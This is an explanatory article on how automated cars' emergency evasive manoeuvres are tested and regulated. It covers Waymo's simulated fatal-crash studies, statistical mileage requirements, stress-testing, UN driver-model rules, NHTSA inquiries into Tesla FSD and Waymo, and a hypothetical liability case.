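Under the fifth rule of RSS, a car must avoid a crash that someone else causes whenever it safely can. This ability is hard to test because serious crashes are rare and engineers can't stage them with real people. Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary that runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has tested its software in simulated copies of real fatal crashes. The results also give a rough idea of how often a car needs nearly all its grip to avoid a crash, which matters for the Stanford group's argument for emergency swerves.

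### Ten years of fatal crashes in Chandler

For *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (2021), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues started with all 107 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, a city near Phoenix where Waymo carries passengers. They obtained records for 92. An outside engineering firm, which didn't know the work was for Waymo, reconstructed how the vehicles had moved before each impact.

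Waymo's software then took the place of one driver at a time. The study covered only cars and other light vehicles, on roads with speed limits of up to 45 mph (72 km/h), which left 91 drivers in 72 crashes. Scanlon and colleagues classed 52 of the drivers as initiators, who made the first unexpected move, such as running a red light, and the other 39 as responders, who had to react to someone else's move.

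The engineers adjusted the timing so that the software's car and the other road user would still collide if neither reacted. Without this adjustment, if the original driver had been speeding, software that kept to the limit might avoid the crash simply by reaching the junction after the other car had gone. During the simulation, the other road user took no evasive action, although real drivers often brake at the last moment. The engineers ran each case five times and counted the worst result.

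| Role the software took | Cases | Avoided without urgent action | Avoided by hard braking or steering | Milder crash | Same crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 20 | 12 | 4 | 3 |

The first row is unsurprising, since the software stops at red lights and isn't affected by alcohol or fatigue. In the three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the car from behind. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that automated cars may cause crashes in ways that humans don't, and that a collection of human crashes can't reveal those.

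Of the 84 crashes the software avoided, 72 needed only ordinary caution, such as keeping a safe gap or slowing early for a car that might pull out. The other 12, or 14 per cent, needed hard evasive action.

### How much of this was limit driving?

The study counts an action as urgent if the car brakes at more than 0.5 g (4.9 m/s²) or turns faster than 8.3 degrees per second. Braking at 4.9 m/s² uses 56 per cent of the grip available on dry asphalt. At 20 m/s, turning at 8.3 degrees per second requires a sideways acceleration of 2.9 m/s², which uses about a third of the grip. Some of the 12 manoeuvres may therefore have been well short of the handling limit.

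The software also took evasive action in the four crashes that it made milder. In each, another driver turned left across the car's path at the last moment. In the best case, the software cut the impact speed from 39 to 13 mph (63 to 21 km/h) and the estimated risk of serious injury from 11 to 0.7 per cent. In the worst, it cut the speed only from 43 to 35 mph. Limit driving could have played a part in at most 16 of the 91 cases, including these four.

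These proportions probably don't hold in places with snowy winters. The road was dry in every Chandler crash for which police recorded the surface. On packed snow, a car couldn't brake harder than the study's threshold, and some of the gentler responses would take it to the limit of its tires' grip.

### Comparison with a driver who is always watching

The drivers in fatal crashes are a low standard to beat, because many of them were impaired. In a 2022 follow-up, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues compared the software with a simulated human who is sober and always looking at the danger. They call this model NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict", and note that no real driver is this consistent.

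NIEON's response time, based on work by Engström and colleagues, depends on how quickly the evidence of danger builds up. It reacts sooner to a car that suddenly turns across its path than to one that creeps forward. Once it reacts, its braking rises by 30 m/s² every second to a maximum of 8.3 m/s². It can also swerve with up to 6.4 m/s² of sideways acceleration. Combined as vectors, the two maxima come to 10.5 m/s², more than the friction circle allows at μ = 0.9. Unless the simulator also caps the total, the model could brake and swerve harder than a real car.

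The comparison covered the 16 cases in which Waymo's software had taken urgent action. The software avoided 12 crashes (75 per cent) and NIEON avoided 10 (62.5 per cent). Compared with the original crashes, the software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93 per cent and NIEON by 84 per cent. The engineering society SAE published the study in April 2026, and Scanlon and colleagues (2026) give the same figures there. (The 2021 study also contains the figure 62.5 per cent, but there it is the share of avoided responder crashes, 20 of 32, that needed no urgent action.)

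A difference of two crashes is weak evidence. If two equally good drivers had different outcomes in only two cases, the first would do better in both a quarter of the time. The injury estimates are more convincing because the injury risk was lower with the software in all six cases where either the software or the model crashed. That would happen by chance only 1 time in 64.

Scanlon and colleagues attribute Waymo's advantage over NIEON mainly to faster responses. In three of NIEON's six crashes, it had not begun to evade before impact, so extra grip would have made no difference.

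Even when a driver reacts in time to brake, responding slightly sooner can reduce the impact speed more than braking slightly harder. Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s and another blocks the road 40 m ahead. A driver who responds after 1.2 seconds and brakes at 8.3 m/s² hits it at 11.6 m/s. Braking at 8.8 m/s², which uses the full grip of a dry road, lowers the impact speed to 10.9 m/s. Responding 0.2 seconds sooner, with the original braking, lowers it to 8.2 m/s.

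### Thousands of scenarios, and who chooses them

Waymo runs a larger programme of the same kind, with thousands of simulated situations in which a car would probably have to brake or steer urgently. They come from crash records, recordings of ordinary human driving and Waymo's own road tests. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes the programme, which uses NIEON as the standard for passing the tests.

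To check the scenario database's coverage, the engineers reviewed 419 events from road testing in which a test driver had taken over and a simulation predicted a collision started by someone else. The database had nothing similar to 106 of these events, about a quarter, so the engineers added new scenarios. The additions improved the database, but a collection designed to be representative had missed many situations that occur on the road. Measuring how much is still missing would require a new set of events.

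Comparison with NIEON doesn't test whether Waymo's software was cautious enough before the danger arose, so Waymo has to test that separately. NIEON takes over from the software at the moment of danger, with the speed and position that the software chose. This isolates how well the software reacts, but if the software approaches a junction too fast, NIEON arrives too fast as well, and both may crash. In one example from the 2022 paper, a new software release slowed down where the old one had passed, and had more simulated collisions. Measured against NIEON, the increase was only one collision, partly because the new behaviour also changed the moment at which NIEON began to evade.

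Waymo also chooses the scenarios, writes the simulator and sets the standard. An outside firm did the Chandler reconstructions, which removed one source of bias, but other researchers can't repeat the tests without Waymo's software. The reconstructions mostly left out other traffic, which might have hidden the danger or occupied the lane that the car swerved into. In the 2021 study, the simulated sensors performed as real ones do on average, but a real sensor may do worse at the critical moment. Some choices made the tests harder. For example, the NIEON comparison assumed that every part of the software ran unusually slowly.

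The dry roads are the most serious gap for driving near the handling limit, because a simulator that is accurate for ordinary braking may still be wrong there. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) says that neither simulation nor driving alone provides enough information to decide that a car is ready.

### How many miles would be enough?

Suppose that crashes of some kind happen independently at a rate of λ per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is

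P = e^(−λn)

If the true rate were λ or higher, a crash-free run would have a probability of at most e^(−λn). To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is lower than λ, a tester needs this probability to be no more than 0.05, which gives

n ≥ −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3/λ

American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. A fleet would therefore have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its rate is lower. Even a fleet whose true rate was 20 per cent below the human one would probably fail this test, because it would average 2.4 fatal crashes over that distance and have only a 9 per cent chance of having none. Once crashes occur, the tester needs many more miles to tell a small improvement from luck. Scanlon and colleagues cite estimates that statistically significant results on fatal crashes would require more than 10 billion miles.

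Testing a rare manoeuvre on the road also takes a lot of driving. Suppose a car has to swerve at the handling limit once every million miles, and its maker wants to show that fewer than one swerve in 100 fails. The maker needs 300 swerves without a failure, which takes 300 million miles, or 3 billion if the car has to swerve only once every 10 million miles. The maker could stage 300 swerves on a test track far sooner, but they are good evidence only if the staged emergencies resemble real ones in friction, traffic and warning time.

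By the same rule, Chandler's perfect score of no failures in 52 initiator cases is compatible with a failure rate of up to 3/52, or about 6 per cent.

### What 271 million driverless miles show

In September 2026, Waymo announced that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82 per cent (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). Loupia (2026) reports in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* that the cars drove 271 million miles without a driver and that the reductions were larger for pedestrians and cyclists.

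These figures imply about 1,026 expected injury crashes and 185 actual ones. Those numbers are large enough that chance adds little uncertainty to the result. If the human benchmark is right, the true reduction is probably between 79 and 85 per cent. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so the result doesn't depend on the company's judgement of blame.

Serious injuries are rarer, so the estimate is less certain. In Waymo's figures up to March 2026, which cover about 220 million miles, serious-injury crashes were 94 per cent lower than expected, or 47 fewer. This implies about 50 expected crashes and three actual ones. With so few, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 82 to 99 per cent. Even 271 million miles without a fatal crash would fall slightly short of the 300 million the rule requires.

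TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports similar results from an independent study associated with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as the exception. The city accounts for only about 7 per cent of the miles in Waymo's March figures, so a poor result there would hardly affect the company's total.

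The 82 per cent reduction is strong evidence that the cars are safer where they operate, but not that they are good at emergency manoeuvres. In the Chandler simulations, ordinary caution alone avoided the crash in 79 per cent of cases. The simulations covered fatal crashes in one city, while the reduction is in injury crashes across several, but the similarity of the two figures suggests that a car could achieve most of such a reduction without braking hard.

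The result also applies only to the conditions in which the cars drove. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars use only pre-mapped urban roads. About 90 per cent of the miles up to March were in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, where ice is rare. Waymo's benchmarks are for surface streets, and the company has paused its driverless freeway rides.

### Searching for the crash

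Instead of waiting for a dangerous situation, testers can search for one. In falsification, a program controls everything in a simulation except the car under test, and tries to make that car crash. Adaptive stress testing, which engineers first used on collision-avoidance software for aircraft, looks for the *most likely* way to fail. If x₁, …, x_T are the disturbances at each step, such as a pedestrian's movements or a sensor error, the program tries to maximise

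log p(x₁) + … + log p(x_T), on condition that the car crashes

where p(x) is the probability of each disturbance, given what came before. Without this term, the search would tend to find absurd crashes in which everything goes wrong at once.

For example, suppose a car drives at 10 m/s towards a stationary obstacle 20 m away. Its sensor scans the road every 0.25 seconds, or every 2.5 m, and misses the obstacle in 1 per cent of scans. To avoid false alarms, the car brakes only after detecting the obstacle in two scans in a row. Braking at 8 m/s², it needs 6.25 m to stop, so it has six useful scans, the last at 7.5 m from the obstacle.

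Only 2⁶, or 64, patterns of detections and misses are possible, and 21 of them end in a crash. The most likely crash patterns have three misses, as when the sensor alternates between detecting and missing the obstacle. In that case, the car never brakes, even though it detects the obstacle three times. Random testing would find a crash about once in 250,000 runs, but a search finds one within 64 runs.

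The engineers can also use the search to see what to fix. If the car brakes after seeing the obstacle in any two of three consecutive looks, the alternating pattern no longer causes a crash, though this depends on assumptions that the search didn't test.

| Braking rule and conditions | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| Two looks in a row, braking at 8 m/s² | 1 in 250,000 |
| Two looks in a row, braking at 5.5 m/s² | 1 in 10,000 |
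| Two of three looks, braking at 8 m/s² | 1 in 17 million |
| Either rule, if half of all misses lead to another miss | At least 1 in 3,200 |

On a road with less grip, the car has to start braking earlier and loses its last useful look, so two misses are enough. In the final row, the misses persist, for instance because of low sun, so the sensor may miss the obstacle in all six looks, and the new rule doesn't help.

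In this example, a program can try every pattern, so finding no crash would prove that none exists in the simulation. Realistic problems have too many patterns to try. If a pedestrian can also choose among five accelerations at each look, there are a million sequences, and with two such pedestrians, each seen or missed separately, there are a trillion. The program instead uses tree search or reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. It typically receives a higher reward for a near miss than for a wide one, so it can improve before it causes a crash. If it finds no crash, the car may be safe, or the search may have stopped too soon or looked in the wrong place. Even an exhaustive search can't find a failure caused by something missing from the simulator, such as black ice.

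Making the other cars in a simulation behave realistically is also difficult. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) compares simulated crashes with real ones. Real drivers brake harder as a collision approaches, while two earlier programs mostly made the other car accelerate into the car under test. The paper's own generator, CrashSim, reproduces the braking. A planner tested only against cars that ram it might become too cautious and still be unprepared for a driver who panics and stops.

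Some crashes are unavoidable, so testers also have to decide which ones count against the car. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* takes its main reference driver for this from UN Regulation 157.

### The driver model in UN Regulation 157

Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways while a human stays ready to take over. It has been in force since 22 January 2021, according to the United Nations. It originally applied only at speeds up to 60 km/h. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) records an amendment that raised the limit to 130 km/h and added lane changes.

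The system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. The regulation's guidance covers three situations: another car cuts in, the car ahead changes lanes and reveals a slower one, or the car ahead brakes. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) explains that a collision counts as preventable if a simulated "skilled and attentive human driver" would have avoided it. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, a study from the European Commission's research centre, describes two driver models for this purpose.

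*A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) describes the fuzzy safety model, which brakes early and gently so that it rarely has to brake hard. It reacts in 0.75 seconds, brakes at up to 4 m/s² where possible and never exceeds 6 m/s², about two thirds of what dry asphalt allows.

A car can therefore meet this standard without driving at its handling limit. Suppose it travels at 30 m/s and another car cuts in at a steady 20 m/s. Ignoring the time the brakes take to build up force, a driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² needs a gap of about 16 m to avoid a collision. An automated car that reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 8.8 m/s² needs about 8 m. If the gap is 12 m, the collision counts as unpreventable under this model, although an automated car braking at the handling limit could avoid it.

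The regulation relies more on distance. In the text reproduced by Lexploria, a car at 60 km/h must stay at least 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 m, behind the car ahead. If the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² and the follower can brake at only 6 m/s², the follower still has about 1.25 seconds to react.

*Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* finds a weakness in the method. It ran the driver models on recorded traffic and on simplified versions of the same events, in which a few numbers describe each vehicle's motion. How much the simplification changed the results depended on the situation, the driver model and the test criterion. Whether a collision counts as preventable may therefore depend partly on how an engineer represents the vehicles' motion.

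### The new UN rules and the safety case

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted rules for cars that drive themselves without a human ready to take over. The rules come in two versions with the same requirements. Countries that apply the version under a 1958 agreement recognise one another's approvals. The United States, Canada and China voted for the version under a 1998 agreement, which does not provide for mutual recognition, CTV News reports.

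The 1958 version, draft Regulation 185, was not yet in force in early December 2026. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected it to take effect in about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027.

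The rules require an automated car to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. They contain few fixed tests. According to meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs, they rely more on audits of how the manufacturer manages safety, monitoring of cars after sale, and a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell.

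Manufacturers also have some freedom in defining the careful human. Under proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, they must explain how they apply the concept, and no single approach is presumed to be better. One company could use NIEON, which brakes at up to 8.3 m/s², and another the fuzzy safety model, which brakes at up to 6 m/s². This freedom lets methods improve without a new regulation but makes two companies' results harder to compare.

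A manufacturer whose car swerves at the handling limit would have to show separately in its safety case that the car can detect the danger in time, estimate its grip, confirm that the next lane is empty and follow the planned path while its tyres are close to sliding. Simulations like Waymo's of the Chandler crashes provide some evidence that a car can detect danger in time. To show that it can estimate grip and stay on its path, the manufacturer would need to test real cars on wet and icy surfaces.

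## Tesla and Waymo: assertive driving on public roads

Many people already use cars that drive assertively, though few will ever ride in one that swerves at its handling limit. Tesla lets its customers choose a driving profile, from gentle to aggressive. Waymo sets how assertively its whole fleet drives and changes this through software updates. US regulators have recently investigated or restricted both companies' cars, though often for reasons that may have little to do with assertiveness.

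### From rolling stops to Mad Max

Tesla sells driver-assistance software called Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver watches the road. In October 2020, Tesla added an option that let the car roll at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) through all-way stops, where every driver must halt. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the driver had to enable the option in the profile settings. The car then rolled through only if visibility was good, it detected no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, and every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

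Tesla's rolling-stop option was far from limit driving, since a car at 5.6 mph can stop in 0.4 m on dry asphalt. The danger was that the car might not have detected someone, and a full stop gives the car and that person longer to notice each other. In January 2022, after two meetings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars and disabled the option by software update. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries related to the option.

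A year later, under pressure from NHTSA, Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with the test version of FSD. Fortune (2023) reports that the cars could go straight from a turn-only lane, fail to stop completely or break speed limits.

Tesla tried out Mad Max, the most assertive profile, in 2018 and, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation*, withdrew it after a public outcry. It returned in October 2025 with FSD version 14.1.2. According to the release note quoted in SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*, Mad Max has "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes than HURRY", another profile. Sloth, at the gentle end, accelerates less and stays in its lane, as Gitlin (2025) explains in *Feds probe Tesla about its “Mad Max” mode*. These descriptions don't include speeds or how large a gap each profile needs before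 it changes lane.

The profiles may also have replaced a more precise speed control. In a complaint to NHTSA (2025), the owner of a new Model Y alleged that drivers using the Standard profile could no longer cap the car's speed at, for example, 10 or 15 per cent above the limit. The owner also said that the car often sped on highways and changed lanes aggressively to pass slower vehicles.

Driving at 34.5 m/s instead of 30, an increase of 15 per cent, saves about a minute and a half over 20 km but lengthens the braking distance at full grip on dry asphalt from 51 to 68 m. Frequent lane changes need little grip. Moving 3.5 m sideways in 4 seconds requires a sideways acceleration of at most about 1.3 m/s², or 14 per cent of what a dry road allows. But if the car moves into the middle of a 40 m gap at 30 m/s, the driver behind is only 17.5 m, or 0.6 seconds, away. If the car then has to brake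 hard, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react will probably hit it.

Shepardson (2025), in *US agency acts over reports of Tesla ‘Mad Max’ driver assistance mode*, reports that NHTSA asked Tesla for information about the profile. The agency described this only as contact with the manufacturer, though some outlets called it an investigation. NHTSA also said that the human driver remains fully responsible for obeying traffic laws. *Tesla's FSD 'Mad Max' Mode Promotes Aggressive, Law-Breaking AI Driving* (OECD, 2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, classifies the profile as a hazard, meaning that harm is plausible, but the news reports on the profile's return described no new incident.

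### How Tesla's planner used to search

Ashok Elluswamy, who led Tesla's planning team, described the company's planner at *Tesla AI Day 2021*. The planner first searched among possible manoeuvres, then refined the result by numerical optimisation. In one example, the car had to change lanes twice before a left turn. Changing early meant braking harshly, while changing late risked missing the turn. The planner simulated thousands of options and chose one based on safety, comfort and how easily the car could make the turn.

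Tesla's planner also ran a copy of itself for every relevant vehicle nearby. On a narrow street, it predicted that a slow oncoming car had room to pull over, so the Tesla kept going. A second car approached faster, and the Tesla began to pull over until it detected that the other driver was yielding. Elluswamy said that without such predictions the car would be "too timid" to be practical. The approach relies on other people driving roughly as a Tesla would, although the planner did consider several possible futures for the second car. TUM's racing team made a similar assumption when it tested its planner only against copies of that planner.

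Elluswamy then used a simplified parking problem to argue for adding a neural network to the search. A* search, with straight-line distance to the parking space as its heuristic, needed 400,000 nodes because it kept running into obstacles and backing up. Adding a navigation route to the heuristic reduced this to 22,000. Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible moves and concentrates on the promising ones, needed 288 when a neural network guided it. The network had learned to judge from the whole layout which moves were likely to lead to the space.

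The gain in speed is probably smaller than the drop in node count, because running a neural network at a node usually takes longer than checking for a collision. The guided search is faster than the 22,000-node search only if each of its nodes takes less than 76 times as long. Straight-line distance was also an easy baseline to beat, and Elluswamy called it "a terrible heuristic". Because a learned estimate can be too high or too low, the guided search loses the guarantee of an optimal path that A* has with an admissible heuristic.

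### One network, and fewer reasons to read

Tesla has since replaced more than 300,000 lines of city-driving code with a single neural network trained on millions of video clips, according to the version 12 release note in Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla begins public roll out of FSD Beta v12*. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla made the same change to the rest of the software at the end of September 2024. This design is called end-to-end because the network handles every step from camera images to steering and acceleration.

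In *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* (2025), Elluswamy explains that human preferences are hard to write as code. He shows a car that crosses into the oncoming lane to avoid a puddle. To program this, an engineer would have to weigh the unpleasantness of driving through the puddle against the risk of entering the other lane, for every combination of visibility and traffic. A network can learn the trade-off from examples of people driving.

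A network that imitates human drivers can also learn their bad habits. InsideEVs describes a demonstration of version 12 in which the car slowed at a stop sign but did not halt. Elluswamy remarked that only 0.5 per cent of human drivers stop completely, so the network could start rolling through stop signs without anyone at Tesla choosing that behaviour. In 2022, NHTSA could discuss a list of written conditions with Tesla, and Tesla could switch the rolling-stop option off. To remove the same habit from a network, engineers have to change its training, then test whether the habit has gone and whether anything else has changed.

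Investigators face a similar problem after a crash. With the 2021 planner, they could in principle see which manoeuvres it had evaluated and how it had scored them. An end-to-end network need not produce any alternatives to compare. Elluswamy acknowledges that the older, modular approach was much easier to debug, but argues that engineers can still prompt the network to output the traffic lights and objects it has detected, or to explain a decision in plain language. If it outputs a green light where the light was red, that is useful evidence of a perception error. A verbal explanation is weaker evidence, because a network may give a plausible reason that did not affect the steering.

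Simulation offers a better test. Tesla replays old failures with newer software and can change only one detail of a scene, such as making another car cut in, to measure what the software's decision depends on. However, the simulator is itself a neural network and may be least accurate in the rare situations that matter most.

Other developers have kept search as part of their planners. *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner from the self-driving company Motional that uses tree search to find safe candidate trajectories and a learned score to pick the most human-like one. Engineers could inspect the rejected candidates, even if they couldn't fully explain the score. End-to-end designs can also be made easier to interpret. The model in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) outperformed leading entries on a simulated driving benchmark,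 so a more transparent network doesn't necessarily drive worse.

### The investigation of 2.88 million Teslas

NHTSA opened a formal investigation of FSD on 7 October 2025, covering an estimated 2,882,566 cars. Drivers began to receive the Mad Max profile shortly afterwards, so it can't explain the incidents that prompted the investigation. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. A federal order requires manufacturers to file the crash reports. Most of the 58 reports fall into the groups below, and some complaints alleged more than one kind of failure.

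| Reported behaviour | Crash reports | Owners' complaints | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to obey a red light | 6 | 18 | 1 |
| Entering oncoming lanes or turning the wrong way | 2 | 18 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 4 | 6 | 1 |

The complaints are allegations, but NHTSA itself said that FSD had "induced vehicle behavior that violated traffic safety laws" in a number of incidents. Several occurred at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested that the fault was repeatable. The agency understood that Tesla had since dealt with the problem there. It had not concluded that the cars had a safety defect. Carrier Management (2025) reports that Tesla did not immediately comment on the investigation but issued an FSD update the same week.

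In some of the red-light crashes, the car had apparently come to a complete stop and then driven off. An impatient driver might do this, but so might software that mistook another lane's green light for its own. NHTSA's document doesn't establish which it was, or connect any of the crashes to a driving profile. The rolling-stop recall, by contrast, involved deliberate assertiveness but no known crashes.

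NHTSA is particularly interested in whether a driver could have intervened. Suppose a stationary car starts to accelerate at 2 m/s² against a red light. A driver who brakes fully after 1.5 seconds stops it within 3 m. A driver who relaxed when the car stopped might take 3 seconds to brake, and the car would then travel 11 m, by which time it may be in the path of crossing traffic. Tesla requires drivers to pay constant attention, but they have little reason to expect trouble from a car that has just stopped correctly.

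By December, the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), it added violations at railway crossings and asked Tesla for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. Each timeline had to include what the software detected, what it planned to do and what it showed the driver. With those data, the agency could distinguish a misread light from a bad decision. It also asked how many miles the cars had driven with FSD engaged, which it would need to calculate a crash rate. But it did not ask which profile each driver had selected, so the answers may reveal little about assertive settings.

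Tesla's reply was due on 19 January 2026. Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), a repost on a Chinese news site, reports that Tesla obtained an extension to 23 February, partly because it had 8,313 records to review by hand. It also says that the case was still at the first stage in September, with no recall. NHTSA records show that a separate investigation into how FSD performs in poor visibility has moved to engineering analysis, a more advanced stage.

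In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described three more fatal crashes in which one of Tesla's systems was reportedly switched on. This does not establish that the system caused the crashes. Hill and Parkinson also noted that the federal crash records are redacted, and this limits what outsiders can learn from them.

### Robotaxis near schools

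The newest allegation is that Tesla's robotaxis, which can operate without a human driver, exceed posted speed limits in active school zones. NHTSA received a petition making this claim on 23 September 2026. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) puts the fleet at about 1,000 vehicles and lists four reports, three of them from social media, with no crashes or injuries. On 9 October the agency opened a review to decide whether to grant the petition. It had not yet decided whether to investigate (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*).

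Speeding near a school is potentially far more dangerous than the rolling stop. A car at 20 mph (32 km/h) that reacts in half a second can stop within 9 m on dry asphalt. From 30 mph, it would still be travelling at 26 mph (42 km/h) after 9 m. These speeds are illustrative, because NHTSA's summary doesn't include the robotaxis' speeds. It doesn't give a cause either. A car might speed because its designers let it exceed limits slightly, or because it didn't detect that the lower school-time limit was in force.

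### Waymo's "confidently assertive" cars

Waymo has openly made its cars more assertive. Chris Ludwick, a senior director at the company, says in The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) that Waymo wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive" and that they had to be for the company to expand in San Francisco's busy traffic. Ludwick argues that overly passive cars disrupt everyone else. David Margines, also of Waymo, says in SFist (2025) that assertive cars are more predictable because they do what people expect of a human driver.

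Not everyone found the Waymos predictable. A pedestrian named Schreiber told the Journal that one began to accelerate as soon as he had passed its front end on a crossing. Many human drivers do the same, but Schreiber was used to Waymos that waited. When a software update changes how thousands of cars drive, people who have learned the old behavior may misjudge the new one.

In WUKY's radio interview *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), the presenter attributed abrupt lane changes and illegal U-turns to the new programming. The timing makes this plausible, and Waymo confirms the general change. But Waymo doesn't mention illegal turns in its statements about assertiveness, and a mapping error or a missed sign could equally have caused them.

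The link is weaker still for the most serious action against the company. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that three of them had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The department called the repeated incursions an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective action. Waymo complied and extended the pause to its other markets while it evaluated the cars' performance, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered freeway rides in five areas.

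The department does not blame assertive driving in its explanation. Cars that enter a closed section have most likely failed to recognise the closure, and a more timid car with the same perception could make the same mistake. Assertiveness seems a more likely factor in another incident, when a Waymo appeared to try to get around a traffic break. In a traffic break, highway patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them. A planner that had learned to pass slow vehicles might try to get around them, but only if it also failed to recognise the traffic break. Waymo could use its logs to check whether an older, more passive version would have stayed behind.

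### Do timid cars cause harm?

The best case for assertiveness is that waiting times rise steeply with caution. Suppose a car wants to pull out onto a road where vehicles pass at random, at an average of q per second, and it insists on a gap of at least T seconds. Its average wait is

(e^(qT) − qT − 1)/q

| Gap the car insists on | Average wait, 600 vehicles an hour | Average wait, 900 vehicles an hour |
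|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 2 s | 3 s |
| 6 s | 4 s | 8 s |
| 9 s | 12 s | 25 s |
| 12 s | 26 s | 64 s |

On the busier road, a car that accepts a 9-second gap instead of a 12-second one saves 39 seconds each time, and so does everyone queuing behind it. Going from 6 seconds to 4 saves only 5 seconds and leaves the approaching driver much less margin. If traffic moves at 50 km/h and the car accelerates to that speed at 3 m/s², a 6-second gap leaves that driver 3.7 seconds behind, and a 4-second gap leaves 1.7. Most of the benefit therefore comes from correcting extreme caution, which doesn't require a profile like Mad Max.

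One regular rider's experience supports this part of the argument. Human Progress' *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* quotes the Journal's account of Jennifer Jeffries, who once sat in a Waymo for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. She avoided taking Waymos downtown until they became more agile.

It is harder to show that timid cars cause injuries. False alarms like those in Pek's tests could get a cautious car hit from behind. But hesitating at a junction is different from braking suddenly in moving traffic, and a following driver who keeps a proper distance can avoid a collision in either case. Three cars in Waymo's Chandler simulations were hit from behind, but not because they were too cautious.

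Waymo says more human-like driving has made its cars safer, although SFist notes that it had not seen the company's data. Waymo's low overall crash rate is not enough to confirm the claim, because it combines miles from before and after the change. Comparing crash rates on the same streets before and after the change would be more informative, especially if rear-end crashes were counted separately from crashes with pedestrians and crossing traffic. More assertive driving could reduce rear-end crashes while increasing the others.

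## Who pays when an evasive manoeuvre injures someone: one crash under four legal systems

No court appears to have ruled yet on a case in which a driverless car injured someone while swerving at its handling limit. This section therefore uses a hypothetical crash to show how the law in Britain, Germany, the European Union and the United States would probably treat one.

### The crash

A driverless taxi is travelling at 18 m/s (65 km/h) in the outer of two lanes when a child runs out from the central reservation, 21 m ahead. The car responds after 0.2 seconds, with 17.4 m left. Its planner assumes dry asphalt everywhere (friction coefficient μ = 0.9). On that assumption, the car would still hit the child at 4.2 m/s (15 km/h) under full braking. A 2 m sidestep into the inner lane, like the one worked out for the Stanford cars, needs 17.2 m and would miss the child, so the planner chooses it.

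The outer lane is dry, but wet leaves cover the inner one, where μ is only 0.5. The car gains 4.2 m/s of sideways speed over the first metre. It should lose that speed over the second metre, but on the leaves this takes 1.8 m. The car slides 0.8 m too far and seriously injures a cyclist riding near the kerb. With the correct friction, a sidestep ending in the planned place would have needed about 20 m, so the planner should have braked. (These figures treat the car as a point and ignore the time tyre force takes to build up.)

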